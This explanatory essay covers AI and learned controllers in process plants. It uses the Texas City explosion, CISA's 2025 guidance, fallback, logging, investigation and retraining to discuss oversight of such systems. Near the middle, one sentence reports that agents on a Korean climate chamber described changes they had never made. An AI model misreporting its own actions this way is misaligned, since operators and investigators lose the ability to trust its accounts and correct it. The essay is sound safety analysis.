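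When the pressure rose at 12:41 pm, the operators attributed it to overheating at the bottom of the tower, which was common in start-ups. They vented some gas and turned down the furnace. They also began to open the valve to storage, and liquid started to flow out at 12:59 pm. This was the right correction, but it came too late, and the hot liquid leaving the tower warmed the incoming feed through a heat exchanger. The upper part of the tower heated quickly, and the expanding liquid spilled over the top.

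The liquid ran into a pipe down the outside of the tower, where its weight raised the pressure at the relief valves from about 1.4 to 4.4 bar. All three valves opened at 1:14 pm, as they should have. They discharged into an old drum with a stack open to the air, and liquid erupted from the top of the stack. The vapour caught fire at 1:20 pm, probably from an idling truck. Everyone who died was in or near temporary trailers, some as close as 37 m to the drum. A relief device can protect its vessel and still cause a disaster if it discharges somewhere unsafe.

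The tower had no automatic shutdown for high liquid level. A trip that stopped the feed could have prevented the overflow if it had its own working sensor.

A learned controller at Texas City would have received the same false level reading. If engineers had trained it on the refinery's records, it would also have learned from bad examples, because most of the 19 start-ups in the previous five years had not followed the written procedure. A controller that compared the flow in with the flow out might have stopped the feed in time, but so might a conventional alarm on the difference, without AI.

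### Accidents caused by learned controllers

A search of the web and news reports found no public account of a process-plant accident caused by a learned controller. This is only weak evidence that such controllers are safe, because few plants use them, most known installations have run for only a few years, and companies don't have to publish every event that a trip stopped in time.

Investigators may also fail to record what kind of controller was in use. ARIA (2015), a French database of industrial accidents, published a study of accidents up to 2012 that automated systems had caused or made worse. It found them by searching accident summaries for keywords and then reading the results, which works only if the summaries mention the automation. A search for AI would not find a report that "the temperature setpoint was too high" if the report didn't mention what chose the setpoint.

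The study shows that automation without machine learning has contributed to accidents. Learned controllers use the same sensors and valves, so they can fail in the same ways, and they also introduce new kinds of failure.

### What nine government agencies advise

In December 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain, published advice on using AI in systems that control physical equipment. Although it comes from security agencies, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is mostly about problems that need no attacker. Its main table lists ten risks, and only one is cybersecurity. The others are:

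- poor training data
- drift, as the process moves away from the conditions the model learned
- decisions that nobody can explain
- false alarms that distract operators
- difficulty in meeting regulations
- operators who rely on the AI and lose their manual skills
- poor compatibility with existing equipment
- added complexity
- decisions that are not reliable enough for critical uses

The guidance is unusually firm that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can invent plausible but false information. It does not precisely define a safety decision. An agent that decides whether to trip a reactor would clearly be making one. It is less clear whether an agent is making one when it changes a temperature setpoint within the limit set by an independent trip, but it would be prudent to apply the same advice if the reactor is close to runaway.

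The agencies also recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision, warning that problems can otherwise escalate before operators notice. This is good advice when operators have time to think. In the sensor example, a person approving each command would have had six seconds and a false reading, so approval would have added little protection. For fast processes, the guidance is more useful where it suggests safety thresholds and alternative sensors that force a human decision before the AI continues. These have to trigger early enough to give the person time to decide.

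CISA recommends that every process using AI be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, with set thresholds for when to do so. Plants should update their existing safety procedures to cover possible AI failures, including how to bypass or replace the AI. They should also train staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. NSA (2025), one of the partner agencies, says AI should be used only if it has clear benefits that outweigh the risks.

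The guidance isn't binding, and it covers all kinds of infrastructure. Its detailed examples are about predicting when equipment will need maintenance, where the AI only reads data. It has no worked example of a policy that moves valves. It also gives no numbers for how quickly a fallback should act or how reliable it should be, so engineers still have to work those out for each process.

### Falling back and keeping the evidence

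After an unsafe decision, operators should first take the controller out of service and bring the process to a known safe condition. Until someone has checked the sensor against an independent one, a shutdown is better than falling back on a conventional loop, which may use the same bad reading, as it would in the sensor example.

They should also leave the protective action in place until they have evidence that the whole vessel is cool and the pressure is steady. One good reading near a cooling coil is not enough. At Mitsui Chemicals, the runaway began only after the operator released the interlock.

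The next task is to save the records before the system overwrites them. CISA recommends logging an AI system's inputs and outputs with their times, under an identity that distinguishes the AI from people and other machines. For a learned controller on a reactor, the useful records are:

- the readings the controller received
- the action it proposed, and the command that the filter or validator passed on
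- the position each valve reached
- the readings from the trip's own sensors
- the exact versions of the policy, filter and model, with their settings
- for a language-model agent, its instructions and everything it read before acting

Recording the filter's input is as important as recording its output. A log containing only the final command of 314.7 K would not show that the policy's original command was 320 K, or that the policy and the filter had both relied on a reading of 340 K. An agent's own account cannot replace these records, since the agents on the Korean climate chamber reported changes they had never made.

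### Finding the cause

Investigators can replay the decision, changing one input at a time. If the policy in the sensor example receives the true temperature of 350 K, it proposes coolant at 300 K, which is correct. The policy did what its designers intended, and the failure was in the sensor and the lack of any check on it. If the policy had also proposed 320 K at the true temperature, investigators would look at its training instead. A language model may answer differently each time it receives the same text, so investigators would have to repeat the test many times and count how often it makes the bad choice.

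Investigators should keep looking after they find the first broken part. After Texas City, CSB tested the instruments, held 370 interviews and compared five years of start-ups. It found problems far beyond the operators' mistakes, including budget cuts, a training department reduced from 28 people to eight, and operators who had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. Blaming only the model's error would be as incomplete as blaming only the operators, because somebody chose the model's objective, accepted its tests and decided which sensors it could rely on.

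Near misses deserve the same attention. The stack at Texas City had already released flammable material in eight serious incidents, and most start-ups had produced high liquid levels in the tower. Neither BP nor Amoco, the previous owner, investigated these events. At a plant with a learned controller, the equivalent warnings would be successful trips and large corrections by the safety filter.

### Retraining and responsibility

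Retraining on data from the sensor failure can make the policy worse. The log shows a tank at 350 K heating rapidly with coolant at 300 K. If engineers add this record to the training data without correcting the temperature, the policy learns false physics. They should first restore the true values, then add simulated sensor faults of different sizes and speeds.

The new policy also has to pass the old tests again, because a policy trained to discount low readings may respond badly when the tank really is cold. Engineers should check the filter separately, since it had the same error and retraining the policy won't fix the filter. The plant can then return the policy to service in stages, starting with advice only, as ENEOS did at Yokkaichi. Each stage needs the same written review as any other process change.

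Staffing changes need a review too, particularly if the company plans to run the plant with fewer operators because AI has taken over part of the work. CSB recommended in 2007 that American regulators require safety reviews of organisational changes such as staff cuts. In March 2025, CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* listed that recommendation as still open and the regulator's response as unacceptable. An American company could therefore have to review the installation of a learned controller but not the loss of the operators who knew how to run the unit by hand.

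CISA states that people remain responsible for functional safety and advises plants to define in advance what the owner, the AI vendor, the equipment supplier and the installer must each do. It also wants vendors to tell their customers if they find that an AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. These duties belong in the contract, because after an accident each company will have a reason to blame another.

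The company that runs the plant will usually be the first held responsible for an unsafe decision. After the Texas City refinery explosion, BP paid a $21 million fine, then the largest in OSHA's history. An operator who had four seconds to override a control policy, with a screen that showed the wrong temperature, should not be held responsible for the decision to install that policy.
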